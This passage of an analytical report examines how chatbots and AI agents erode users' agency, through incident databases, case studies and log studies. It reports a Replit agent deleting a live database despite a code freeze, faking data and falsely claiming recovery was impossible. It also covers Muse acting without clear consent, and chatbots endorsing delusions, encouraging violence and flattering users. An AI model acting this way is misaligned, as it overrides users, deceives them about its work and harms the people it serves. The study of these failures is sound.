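- **Harassment and violence (34%):** sexual misconduct, antisocial acts and physical aggression, mostly in role play
- **Relational transgression (26%):** disregard for the user's feelings, control, manipulation and infidelity
- **Misinformation (19%):** false claims about the world or about Replika itself
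- **Verbal abuse and hate (9%)**
- **Encouraging substance abuse or self-harm (7%)**
- **Privacy violations (4%):** mainly remarks implying that Replika was watching the user

Control and manipulation, the behaviours closest to agency loss, together account for about 10% of the instances. Control is open pressure. In one example, a user asked whether to leave work early, and Replika said yes, because the user wanted to spend more time with it. Manipulation is subtler and includes expressing jealousy of the user's friends or hinting that it would like a necklace that costs money.

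Zhang and colleagues also assign the chatbot one of four roles, depending on who started the harmful behaviour and how directly the chatbot took part:

| | Chatbot takes part directly | Chatbot encourages or allows it |
|---|---|---|
| **Chatbot starts it** | Perpetrator: insults the user | Instigator: brings up drug use approvingly |
| **User starts it** | Facilitator: offers to help a user who wants to drink heavily | Enabler: agrees with a user who praises a Nazi leader |

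The roles help assign responsibility. By the Raines' account, Adam raised his suicidal thoughts first, so ChatGPT was an enabler when it validated them and a facilitator when it gave practical information. OpenAI emphasises in its defence that Adam already had these thoughts, but under this scheme that changes the chatbot's role without excusing its behaviour.

Long conversations are harder to fit into the table. Brooks made a loose remark about mathematics, ChatGPT called it important, he developed it, and ChatGPT made it sound even more important. Neither of them clearly started the delusion. Zhang and colleagues accept that users and chatbots can produce harm together, but their scheme still requires a single initiator. A short excerpt may also begin long after the idea first came up.

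The taxonomy's 13 behaviours also do not include agreement, the step that matters most in the lawsuits. Zhang and colleagues discuss it as "algorithmic conformity", the tendency to affirm a user's views uncritically, and warn that it could weaken critical thinking. But they code it only when the user says something obviously harmful. Their source may explain this, because people post screenshots when a companion insults them or "cheats" on them, but are less likely to complain about being told that they are right.

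The researchers found harmful behaviour in 29% of the excerpts, but users had chosen which moments to share, and some had provoked Replika to see what it would do, for example by giving it imaginary weapons. GPT-4o classified most of the excerpts, and its agreement with the human coders was only fair (a kappa of 0.66). All the posts date from March 2023 or earlier, before the models in the lawsuits existed.

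Zhang and colleagues also propose a new category, "relational harm", for damage to a user's relationships and ability to form them. This category describes the withdrawal step better than anything in the general taxonomies. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) instead focuses on which traits of a companion could cause harm. That approach would suit constant agreement better, because no single message has to be objectionable.

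### What happens when a coder classifies a case

DeCruise's case is a good test because the OECD's database entry, *Student Sues OpenAI After ChatGPT Allegedly Triggers Psychosis* (2026), already classifies it as an incident. The entry's software-generated explanation bases that classification on severe psychological harm, including his time in hospital. The summary presents his belief that he was a prophet as what led to that harm.

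AIAAIC's taxonomy could record more. A coder could mark psychological harm as actual, because the lawsuit explicitly alleges a hospital stay and a diagnosis. Over-reliance also fits, and the alleged emotional dependence could count as addiction. Agency loss is more doubtful. Someone who thinks he is a prophet can hardly make informed decisions about his studies or health, but a lawsuit about psychosis doesn't have to allege this, so a strict coder would mark agency loss as potential or leave it out.

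The MIT tracker would probably code the cause as AI, unintentional and post-deployment. Because of the alleged emotional dependence, the most likely risk subdomain is 5.1, "overreliance and unsafe use", so the case would not appear under 5.2, "loss of human agency and autonomy". The case would score high in the harm scale's new psychological category. The false belief might also count as epistemic harm, but only if the model had listed it as a harm when summarising the incident.

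| Stage, as alleged | AIAAIC | MIT tracker |
|---|---|---|
| He comes to depend on ChatGPT | Over-reliance, possibly addiction | Subdomain 5.1 |
| He believes that he is a prophet and cuts himself off | Agency loss, probably "potential" or missing | Possibly epistemic harm |
| He becomes psychotic and goes to hospital | Actual psychological harm | High psychological harm |

If he had recovered before the last stage, the case might never have reached a database. Loss of life would dominate any coding of Adam Raine's case even more. Under Li and colleagues' limit of two harms, a coder could record only one other harm for everything that happened between September and April. The exchange in which Adam wanted someone to stop him would appear only in the written description.

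The courts have a similar bias. The eight attorneys general mention harm to critical thinking, but Bernard and Hendrix found that their examples concentrate on physical harm and what might lead to it. That focus is reasonable for preventing deaths or winning damages. For research on agency, database coders could record separate dates for when the user first relied on the chatbot, when they first acted on a belief it had encouraged, and when the crisis came. For Brooks, the second date would fall within three weeks of the first, and the crisis date might be blank.

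## Documented cases: advice followed and actions taken without the user's consent

A user can lose control of a decision without weeks of conversation or a delusion. Sometimes the user still decides but relies on a chatbot's judgment, as Jake Moffatt did with Air Canada's refund rules. In other cases, an AI agent acting for the user does something the user never approved. Users can ignore bad advice, but they may learn of an agent's decision only after the agent has carried it out.

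### A dog put down on a chatbot's advice

A woman whose elderly dog had diarrhoea asked for advice from VERA, a ChatGPT-based service run by the pet health start-up AskVet. VERA answered that the dog was at the end of his life and recommended euthanasia. The woman was distressed and didn't reply at first. VERA, which had her location, sent a list of nearby clinics, and she eventually had the dog put down.

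This account is third-hand. AskVet's chief executive, Cal Lai, told the story at an AI conference, the writer Laura Preston described his talk in the magazine *n+1*, and Futurism reported what she wrote. Lai had a commercial reason to make VERA sound persuasive. Preston, who was appalled, is the source of the claim that VERA used "a series of escalating tactics". The story includes no account from the woman or from a vet who examined the dog.

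The decision was irreversible, and the woman and her dog bore the whole loss. Li and colleagues assumed that the dog should have lived, but her agency depends more on whether she had good grounds for her decision. Many things cause diarrhoea in an old dog, and VERA couldn't examine him. Unless the woman had described much more serious symptoms, her grounds were poor even if the advice was right.

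A kinder reading of Lai's version is that the woman was in denial and VERA helped her face the truth, as a good vet might. But Lai told the audience that the point of the story was that she "forgot she was talking to a bot". If so, she gave the advice more weight because she was mistaken about where it came from. That would be the best evidence of harm to her judgment, though Lai was guessing at what she thought.

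### Bromide instead of salt

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history who went to an emergency department because he feared that his neighbour was poisoning him. He had poisoned himself by using sodium bromide in place of table salt for three months. Bromide was a common ingredient of sedatives a century ago, and too much of it can cause paranoia and hallucinations. The level in his blood was more than 230 times the top of the normal range.

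The man had read that table salt (sodium chloride) was bad for him, and was surprised to find advice only about cutting down on sodium. He had studied nutrition in college, so he decided to experiment by removing chloride from his diet. He told his doctors he had read in ChatGPT that bromide could replace chloride, and he bought bromide online. The doctors suspect the answer referred to another use, such as cleaning.

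The doctors who reported the case never saw the man's conversation with ChatGPT. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide. It said that context mattered, but gave no specific health warning and didn't ask why they wanted to know. This makes the man's account more believable, but it doesn't show what he typed. If he asked a chemistry question and never mentioned food, ChatGPT may have answered correctly, and the dangerous step was his own. If he said he meant to eat the substitute, ChatGPT made a much worse mistake.

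The harm fell on the man himself, and most of it was reversible. He spent three weeks in hospital, came off antipsychotic medication before he left, and was still stable two weeks later. When Live Science contacted OpenAI for its article *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT*, a spokesperson pointed to the company's terms, under which users should not rely on the output as their only source of information or use the service to diagnose or treat a health condition.

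The man had already decided to avoid chloride before he consulted ChatGPT, but he lacked a fact about how to do it safely. The psychosis that followed reduced his agency far more than the missing fact had, because he became too ill to judge his situation, tried to escape from the hospital, and was held there involuntarily. Bromide would have had the same effect if he had found the idea in an old chemistry book, so the direct harm to his agency from ChatGPT was one badly informed decision about his diet.

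### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, which runs an online community and events for entrepreneurs, was building software with an AI agent from the coding platform Replit. He had declared a code freeze, so the agent was not supposed to change anything, but it deleted the live production database, which held the company's real data. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152*, the agent also reportedly produced fake data and fabricated test results. In a news report that the AI Incident Database reproduces, Lemkin complains that he had told the agent 11 times, in capital letters, not to do it.

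The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the database. He recovered the data himself, according to Fortune (2025). The explanation in the OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) nevertheless cites "permanent data loss", perhaps because the OECD's software used the first news stories.

Lemkin and SaaStr bore most of the loss, mainly through disruption and recovery work. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and offered Lemkin a refund (SFist, 2025). Replit also began automatically separating development databases from live ones and added a mode that lets users plan with the agent without risking their live code.

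The deletion overrode a decision Lemkin had already made. The false claim about recovery could have harmed his next decision too, as bad advice from a chatbot can, because if he had believed it, he would have given up on data he could still get back. He kept control of that decision only because he tried the rollback despite the claim.

### Three cases from 2026

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database and all the backups of PocketOS, a rental management platform, in nine seconds. According to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), the agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 through the coding tool Cursor, had misinterpreted a routine task. The outage lasted 30 hours and harmed both PocketOS and its customers. The deleted data included reservations and customer records. The OECD entry treats the data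 as lost, but the OECD's Replit entry gives reason for caution about whether the loss was permanent.

TechRadar's *‘You gotta never do that again’* reports that in September Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology in Toronto, asked Meta's personal agent, Muse, to manage his Facebook Marketplace listings for a day. When a buyer named Usman asked about a keyboard, Muse agreed to a low price and sent him Robb's home address. Usman arrived with his wife and daughter and wrote that he was outside. Muse replied, "yep I'm here!", but Robb was out and didn't know anyone was coming. Usman gave up after 20 minutes and later received an apology for "missing" him. He told the Guardian that he thought he was talking to Robb the whole time, according to Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026).

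Robb told Muse to check with him before agreeing to another pickup, but he couldn't take back his address, so he lost some privacy. Usman's family lost much of an evening.

It is less clear that Muse exceeded its permissions. Robb had entered his address as the pickup location, though he says he never agreed to let Muse share it. David Singleton of Meta said the company had looked into similar reports and consistently found that Muse followed instructions and asked for permission correctly. Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, pointed out that those findings didn't settle what had happened to Robb. By October, according to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026), Robb was saying that a standing setting for Marketplace messages had let Muse arrange the visit. He had expected Muse to ask again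 before anyone came.

In the third case, a journalist asked Muse to book two nights at a Marriott hotel in Santa Monica. Muse displayed a message that the payment had failed, although it had gone through. When the journalist produced a screenshot of the charge, Muse supplied a confirmation number, but it had booked the same stay twice. Hotel staff cancelled one booking, which saved the journalist another $408 plus taxes and fees. These details come from Le Fil IA's *L'agent Muse de Meta a failli me coûter 414 dollars* (2026), an AI-written summary of an article in The Information, so they are less certain than those of the keyboard sale.

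If the hotel had refused, the journalist might have struggled to recover the money. *Can You Get Your Money Back* (Bramwell, 2026) describes the legal protection for agents' financial mistakes as murky. Better records would help only partly. Google's Agent Payments Protocol records what each participant in a transaction saw, but Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) argues that this doesn't help when an agent buys something its user didn't approve. For example, a record might show that someone authorised a hotel booking, but not whether the authorisation covered a second one.

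### Was the harm to agency?

One test is to imagine each event without the damage to property, health or privacy, and ask whether the user would still have lost control of something.

| Case | Damage | What is left without the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | Possibly an avoidable death | A grave decision made on poor grounds |
| Bromide | Psychosis, three weeks in hospital | A misinformed choice about diet |
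| Replit | Disruption, temporary loss of data | An explicit order overridden |
| PocketOS | 30-hour outage, lost records | A deletion nobody requested |
| Keyboard sale | Disclosed address, wasted trip | An invitation the seller didn't know about |
| Hotel | Nearly $408 | A booking nobody requested |

Every row has something left, which suggests the test is too easy to pass. Almost any accident leads to an outcome the victim would have decided against. A builder who misreads the plans and knocks down the wrong wall damages the house, but it would be odd to say he has taken away the owner's agency.

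A stricter test is whether the system made a decision that the user had reserved or could reasonably expect to make. Replit's agent meets this test most clearly, because Lemkin had explicitly forbidden changes. Even if it had deleted only useless data, it would still have overridden him. The PocketOS deletion looks more like a mistake, at least on the OECD's account, which mentions a misread task but no instruction against deleting anything. The second hotel booking was probably an error too. The false message about the payment was more of a threat to the journalist's judgment, since someone who believed it might well have paid again.

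The keyboard sale is the most useful case for this question because it caused so little material damage. Even if Robb had been at home and Usman had paid a fair price, Robb would not have been the one who decided to invite a stranger to his building that evening. Most people would expect to make that decision themselves.

Robb could reasonably be said to have made this decision himself if the setting had made clear what Muse could do. He handed over his listings for a day, supplied a pickup address and allowed Muse to answer messages, and selling a keyboard in person normally means agreeing a price and telling the buyer where to come. But if he reasonably took the setting as permission to answer questions about the keyboard, he consented to much less than what happened. An agent's user can therefore lose control of a decision by misunderstanding a permission when granting it, even if the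 agent then stays within its technical limits.

None of these agent cases shows that the user lost the general ability to make informed decisions. Lemkin recovered his data and Robb set a new rule. Under a strict reading of AIAAIC's definition, they lost control of particular decisions but did not suffer agency loss. The same is true of the bromide patient before he became psychotic, and probably of the dog's owner.

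### Why databases record a system failure

The AI Incident Database's machine classifier, which applies MIT's labels, labeled the Replit case as caused by AI, unintentional, and post-deployment, and placed it in subdomain 7.3, "lack of capability or robustness". Subdomain 5.2, "loss of human agency and autonomy", would also have been defensible, but the classifier has to choose one, and it will usually choose 7.3 for a malfunction as obvious as a deleted database.

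Journalists also write about what the software destroyed and what the company has fixed, and Replit's remedy was largely engineering. Classifying incidents this way is useful to engineers, who can do more about access to live databases than about a customer's sense of control. It also means that classifiers don't have to read permissions and chat logs, which they seldom have. In Robb's case, even people who had seen the screenshots couldn't tell at first whether Muse had exceeded its authority.

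The available harm categories reinforce this tendency. The OECD's incident monitor filed the PocketOS case under two principles, "safety" and "robustness and digital security", and listed the harms as economic or property harm and reputational harm. The explanation refers to the agent's "autonomous decision", but the monitor has no harm type for software making a decision for a company without asking.

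Calling such a case a system failure is accurate but incomplete, and the label will probably become less adequate as agents improve. A more capable version of Muse might have checked Robb's calendar, chosen an evening when he was in and bargained for a better price. It would have been more robust, but it would still have invited a stranger without asking him, and someone coding the incident for malfunctions would have had nothing to record.

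A separate authorisation field would let coders record whether the user had forbidden the action, approved it, or said nothing about it, or whether the parties disagreed. The Replit deletion would go under "forbidden" and the keyboard sale under "disputed". OpenAI already tracks something similar. CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* reports that in September 2026 the company announced a framework for investigating and disclosing misalignment in its models, which includes acting without authorisation.

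### When the agent's user benefits and someone else loses

Usman, whose family stood outside the building, never signed up for Muse. An agent can also affect people who don't use it while serving its user well. Radar Digital's *Meta AI agent reserves luxury products for hours* (2026) reports that, in a test by The Verge, Muse kept renewing 20-minute reservations on ten one-of-a-kind luxury items on the resale site The RealReal. It held them for hours without buying any, which prevented other shoppers from buying them.

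Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, study this kind of side effect mathematically. They call it bystander disempowerment, and build on a measure called empowerment, which captures how much a person's actions influence what happens next:

empowerment = I(actions over the next few steps; state at the end of those steps)

Here *I* is mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing reveals about another. Suppose someone is equally likely to make any of four moves. If each move leads to a different place, seeing where the person ends up reveals which move they made, and their empowerment is 2 bits. If an obstacle leaves only two reachable places, with two moves leading to each, their empowerment falls to 1 bit. If every move leads to the same place, it is zero. The shoppers on The RealReal had close to zero empowerment over those ten items, because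 nothing they clicked would have let them buy one.

Yang and colleagues add up the bystander's empowerment over a whole episode, giving later steps less weight, and compare two assistants:

disempowerment = bystander's empowerment with a reference assistant − bystander's empowerment with the trained assistant

A positive result means that the trained assistant has disempowered the bystander. In the experiments, the reference is an assistant that acts at random.

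The experiments are computer simulations, and no people took part. Each takes place on a grid of five squares by five, with walls and movable boxes. A simulated user and a simulated bystander each head for a goal, and a new goal appears when they reach it. The assistant is trained only to help the user. Yang and colleagues tested four levels of capability and two objectives. One objective was to maximise the user's empowerment, and the other was to infer the user's goal and help achieve it. They generated 100 random layouts for each level of capability, and measured how many led to disempowerment:

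| What the assistant can do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box on the grid | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The main result, that 27–96% of environments showed disempowerment, is the range across these eight combinations. It does not estimate how often real agents disempower people, and a different set of grids could give quite different percentages.

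In the table, an assistant's objective made little difference when the assistant could only move nearby boxes, but a great deal when it could freeze the bystander. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference and learned to stop them. The other assistant assumed the bystander would move at random when it predicted the user's future, so it had less reason to freeze anyone. Giving an assistant more power therefore didn't always make things worse for the bystander.

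Some of that difference may come from using a random assistant as the reference. A random assistant that can freeze the bystander will presumably do so now and then, which makes it easier for a trained assistant to look harmless by comparison. This could help explain the 27%, but not the 96%, which is high despite this effect.

The bystander lost power in several ways. In one layout, the assistant stayed on the bystander's goal. In another, it arranged boxes to leave a narrow gap and stood in the gap. In a third, the bystander started out trapped in a corner by a box, which the assistant left in place because moving it would never help the user. The assistant could do all this without intending to harm the bystander, whose goals it didn't know.

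Empowerment covers only part of agency. It measures a person's influence over outcomes, which is close to Prunkl's practical sense of agency, but not whether their beliefs are true or their values are their own. The bromide patient had as much influence over his future as ever when he bought his salt substitute, but he unknowingly poisoned himself with it. The simulated bystanders also never adapt, whereas a person who keeps finding the same meeting room booked by a colleague's agent can complain or get their own agent.

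Yang and colleagues trained the assistant to increase the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the ordinary assistant had disempowered the bystander, this raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals. The method weighted both people equally, though no weighting is obviously correct. It also requires the assistant to know what actions each bystander could take, which would be difficult for an agent dealing with every other shopper on a website.

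## How often users' judgment is displaced: chat logs and experiments

In December 2025, about one in 1,300 conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude had severe potential to give the user false beliefs. Sharma and colleagues calculated this rate from a random sample of 1.5 million conversations. Unlike an incident database, their sample includes ordinary conversations as well as harmful ones, so it can be used to estimate how common the harmful ones are.

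A sample like this can show how common a kind of conversation is, but not whether the chatbot changed anyone's mind. The best evidence on that comes from experiments that randomly assign people to different chatbots.

### How the Claude study worked

The sample contained 1,499,397 consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. The researchers did not read them. They used Clio, an Anthropic tool in which language models process the transcripts and people see only statistics and summaries. The analysis had four steps:

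1. **Screening:** Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, discarded conversations with little bearing on anyone's judgment, such as purely technical work, and those in which the user had malicious aims. It kept 110,233, or about 7%.
2. **Rating:** The larger Claude Opus 4.5 rated each remaining conversation as "none", "mild", "moderate" or "severe" on seven scales. If the potential for disempowerment was at least moderate, it also looked for signs that the conversation had affected what the user believed or did.
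3. **Description:** Opus described how Claude and the user behaved in the conversations at each level.
4. **Grouping:** Software grouped similar descriptions, and a model summarised each group without identifying anyone.

Three of the scales cover situational disempowerment, one each for beliefs, value judgments and actions. The rating for beliefs depends mainly on what the AI writes. Failing to correct a mistaken statistic is rated mild, and validating a questionable belief is rated moderate. In one severe example from the instructions, a user claims to predict Bitcoin's price from the phases of the moon and wants to invest their life savings, and the AI replies that this could be a genuine edge.

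The ratings for values and actions depend more on how much judgment the user leaves to Claude. Someone who regularly asks Claude whether they are a good person could get a moderate rating even if the answers are sensible. These ratings therefore measure only the potential for users to lose their own judgment, and can't show whether a user has lost it or is willingly deferring.

To check Opus's ratings, a person rated 50 conversations on all seven scales, for a total of 350 ratings. Opus matched the person's level 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. The 96% figure is lenient because there are only four levels, and confusing "moderate" with "severe" still counts as a success. In a separate test on 5,000 conversations, the screening step wrongly discarded about 12% of those that the full analysis rated moderate or severe on any scale.

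Severe cases are so rare that even a small error rate could greatly inflate their count. Opus rated roughly 1,140 conversations as severe for false beliefs. Wrongly giving that rating to 1% of the 110,233 conversations it read would produce about 1,100 false cases, and a test on 50 conversations can't rule out an error rate that low. Many of the cases appear to be real, since the summaries describe Claude endorsing obvious delusions at length, but those summaries are based on descriptions that Opus wrote. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the rates as precise.

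### How common each kind of conversation was

The table combines rates from the paper with those in Anthropic's own summary of it.

| Kind of potential | Mild | Moderate | Severe | Signs that it took effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 (0.076%) | 1 in 2,100 (0.048%) |
| Value judgments not one's own | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Actions against one's values | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 (0.018%) |

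The last column includes both moderate and severe cases. One conversation can appear in several rows, so the share of conversations with at least moderate potential of any kind is between 0.9% and 1.9%.

That share varies greatly by topic. It was about 8% for relationships and lifestyle (nearer 9.5% in a chart on the company's website), about 5% for health and for society and culture, and under 1% for software development, which made up some 40% of all conversations. People presumably ask a chatbot about their partner when they are upset and unsure what to think, whereas a programmer can usually run the code to see whether it works.

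In most conversations that could give users false beliefs, the user voiced a suspicion, Claude confirmed it with words like "CONFIRMED" or "100% certain", and the user built on the confirmation. Claude rarely invented the falsehood. The most common subject was what somebody else was thinking or feeling, though some users came to believe that relatives and intelligence agencies were conspiring against them. Most of these conversations escalated, as Allan Brooks's did when ChatGPT endorsed his mathematical theory.

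On questions of values, Claude typically judged people it knew only from the user's account, calling partners "toxic" or "narcissistic". On questions of what to do, it typically wrote a complete message for the user to send, and in some conversations about dating it specified how many hours to wait before replying. The pattern tended to stay much the same throughout these conversations, with users coming back for a verdict or a script at each new decision.

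Users nearly always asked for this help and rarely objected to it. Anthropic concludes that people voluntarily give up their judgment and that Claude complies. This seems to describe the transcripts fairly, but it also suits Anthropic, which decides how readily Claude complies.

### Signs that a conversation took effect

To find actual disempowerment, Opus looked for users who acted on a false belief or regretted following Claude's advice. Some users cancelled subscriptions, ended relationships or prepared public announcements because of conspiracy theories Claude had endorsed, and most of them still believed the theories when the conversation ended. Others sent a message Claude had drafted and immediately regretted it. Some wrote "It wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition".

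Such signs appeared in about 10% of the conversations with at least moderate potential for false beliefs, and in about 2% of those with at least moderate potential for actions. Sharma and colleagues think these rates are probably minimums, since not everyone reports their regret. This argument is good for actions, where regret was the main clue, but weaker for beliefs, because false alarms could inflate that rate and the team had tested this part of the analysis on only a handful of confirmed examples.

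The absence of any cases for values is weak evidence that users' values did not shift. Someone whose values have shifted without their noticing has no reason to mention it, and Opus processed only one conversation at a time, so it could not compare what a user cared about in March with what they cared about in December.

### Four conditions that went with higher risk

The other four scales measured the amplifying factors. At the severe level they had the following rates:

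- **Vulnerability (1 in 300):** the user is in an acute crisis or has several serious problems at once, such as abuse, illness and debt.
- **Attachment (1 in 1,200):** the user treats Claude as a spouse, for example, or says they don't know who they are without it.
- **Reliance and dependency (1 in 2,500):** the user can't get through the day without Claude. One summary describes people asking whether to shower or eat first.
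- **Authority projection (1 in 3,900):** the user submits to Claude's judgment, in some cases addressing it as "Master".

Both the potential for disempowerment and the signs of it generally became more common as each condition became more severe. Authority projection and attachment were most strongly linked to actual disempowerment.

Some of this correlation comes from the method. The same model rated everything from the same transcript, and a single sentence from a user, such as "tell me what to do, you know better than me", raises the scores for both authority projection and delegated actions. The link between vulnerability and false beliefs is more informative, because the vulnerability rating is about the user's life and the false-belief rating is about Claude's replies.

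### From a rate to a daily total

Sharma and colleagues also estimate what their rates would mean for a chatbot that has 100 million conversations a day:

100,000,000 × 0.00076 = 76,000 conversations a day with severe potential for false beliefs

The same calculation gives about 300,000 conversations a day with a severely vulnerable user. With the rates for signs of an effect, it gives about 48,000 a day in which the user appears to have adopted a false belief and 18,000 in which the user appears to have acted against their values.

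The calculation rests on uncertain assumptions. The 100 million is a round figure for illustration. The calculation also counts conversations rather than people, and one person with a delusion may account for dozens of them. It applies Claude's rate to other chatbots, which behave differently and attract different users. A service that people used only to discuss their relationships might have a rate of 8% for moderate or severe potential, at least four times Claude's overall rate.

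Even if the true rate were a tenth of the estimate, a chatbot of this size would have 7,600 such conversations a day, more than four times the number of incidents in the whole AI Incident Database.

### Approval ratings and the rise over time

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues studied trends in a separate sample of over 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Between late 2024 and late 2025, the share with moderate or severe potential to disempower users rose, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

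The rise came at about the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it was spread over several months, so the new models alone wouldn't explain it. Part of the rise came from a growing share of personal topics, but the rate also rose within those topics. People may have become more willing to confide in Claude. Or, as the models made fewer basic mistakes, users may have left less feedback about failed tasks, leaving personal conversations as a larger share of the sample. Anthropic reports that sycophancy has declined with each generation of its models. If so, a change in users or their feedback seems a more likely cause than more sycophantic models.

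Users' approval of potentially disempowering conversations was generally above average, but it fell below average when there were signs that they had acted against their values. Approval stayed high among users who appeared to have adopted a false belief, which makes sense because people who still believe what Claude told them would see no reason to complain.

This could be a problem because companies train chatbots using preference models, which are built from human ratings and score a chatbot's possible answers. Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's preference models on 360 artificial prompts that invited disempowering answers. For each prompt, they generated up to 32 answers and selected the one the model scored highest. This selection had little effect on how common disempowering answers were, which suggests that training of this kind doesn't push Claude towards such answers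 or do much to remove them.

High approval could also mean that chatbots help people run their own lives. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026), a study by Google researchers and a research firm, followed 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore. They consistently said that AI had increased their agency, and this often mattered more to them than the accuracy of its answers. Their accounts deserve weight, since a person who can finally write a difficult letter has gained a real ability. But people need accurate information to make informed decisions, and Claude's users also approved of conversations that had misled them.

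### A company studying its own product

Mrinank Sharma, who led the study and did the analysis, worked at Anthropic, as did Miles McCain. Anthropic's models did the rating. The two supervisors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had outside affiliations.

The results are unflattering to Anthropic, which makes deliberate bias less likely. Still, Sharma and colleagues had to decide where "moderate" ends and "severe" begins, and a slightly different line could change the headline rate severalfold. They published their instructions so that others could apply them to other chatbots. They also presented the paper in 2026 at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, but conference reviewers can't check ratings of private conversations.

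Outside researchers have gained slightly more access. In spring 2026, Anthropic let three outside institutions design and run their own studies of Claude's usage data through the same tool, since renamed Anthropic Insights. Researchers without such access have to use public chat collections, which over-represent casual use.

### OpenAI's estimates of users in crisis

Two months before the Claude sample, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of a mental health crisis or unusual attachment in a given week. Raicu, who directs the internet ethics programme at Santa Clara University's Markkula Center, notes that OpenAI's chief executive had recently put the number of weekly users at 800 million. Together, these figures give a rough number of people:

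| Sign | Share of weekly users | People per week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% (includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts) |
| Possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

One person can show several signs, so the rows overlap and can't be added to get a total. OpenAI also warns that its detection produces false positives, and compares it to screening for a rare disease, where even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones.

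The first two rows describe a state that many of the users would have been in without ChatGPT. They are closest to the vulnerability scale in the Claude study, and the third row is closest to attachment. None of the rows measures how many people ChatGPT misled. Dividing these figures by the Claude rates would be meaningless, because the ChatGPT figures count people over a week and the Claude rates count conversations.

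OpenAI published the estimates alongside an update to GPT-5 that it said had cut unsatisfactory replies in these areas by 65–80%. OpenAI wrote the standard for a satisfactory reply, though clinicians reviewed it. Clinicians who judged individual replies agreed with one another 71–77% of the time, so even experts often differ about what ChatGPT should say to someone in distress.

### Inside delusional conversations

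Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied how delusions develop, which is hard to learn from rates across all users. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, they collected the complete logs of 19 people whom chatbots had reportedly harmed. Some volunteered through a survey, others came through a support organisation called the Human Line Project, and journalists referred a few. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o.

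The team read the logs and wrote 28 codes, such as "user endorses delusion" and "chatbot claims a unique connection". A Gemini model applied the codes to every message. On a sample of 560 messages, it agreed with the human majority almost as well as the humans agreed with one another (a kappa of 0.57 against 0.61). Neither figure is especially high.

About 15% of the users' messages showed delusional thinking. The chatbots implied that they were sentient in 21% of their messages, and in 37.5% they gave the user or the user's ideas grand significance. One chatbot told a user that their insight could become "multibillion-dollar IP". More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic in some way (more than 80%, according to the paper's introduction). Both figures count summaries of what the user has just said as sycophancy, although a good listener might also offer them.

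Romantic messages and claims of sentience often appeared together. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to do the same within three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. Conversations also continued for more than twice as long, on average, after a romantic message. Moore and colleagues suggest that such messages may keep people talking, but people already absorbed in a conversation may also be more likely to express romantic interest.

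The logs also contain 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated it in about 10%. In response to the 82 messages about violence towards others, it discouraged violence in only 17% of cases and encouraged it in a third. (The paper also gives 17% for encouragement at one point, possibly because of a mix-up between the two figures.) One user wanted to kill employees of an AI company because he thought they had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he first try to bring her back, and then take revenge with her beside him if he still wanted to.

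These percentages describe messages from 19 people whom the researchers chose because something had gone wrong, excluding logs without evidence of delusions. They therefore don't show how many users develop delusions. They also don't show which of the chatbot's behaviors are unusual, because the researchers had no similar logs from users who stayed well. Perhaps GPT-4o told everyone that their ideas were brilliant and most people ignored it.

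*The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) uses logs of the same kind to examine who influenced whom. The researchers built two statistical models of how delusional messages follow one another. In one, the user's messages can affect the chatbot's but not the reverse, while in the other, each can affect the other. The two-way model fitted the logs much better, by a margin far too large to be explained by chance. The chatbots also endorsed delusions in 29% of their messages, compared with 15% for the users.

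This is some of the best evidence that a chatbot does more than mirror a user's illness. If it only mirrored the illness, its messages should add little to a prediction of what the user will write next. But the models use only what appears in the log, so a developing manic episode could still have been driving both sides' messages.

*Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyses 185 accounts, about half from users and most of the rest from relatives and partners. Only 32% mentioned previous mental illness, and 6% mentioned previous psychosis, though some accounts may have left an illness out. Sixteen percent mentioned sleep loss.

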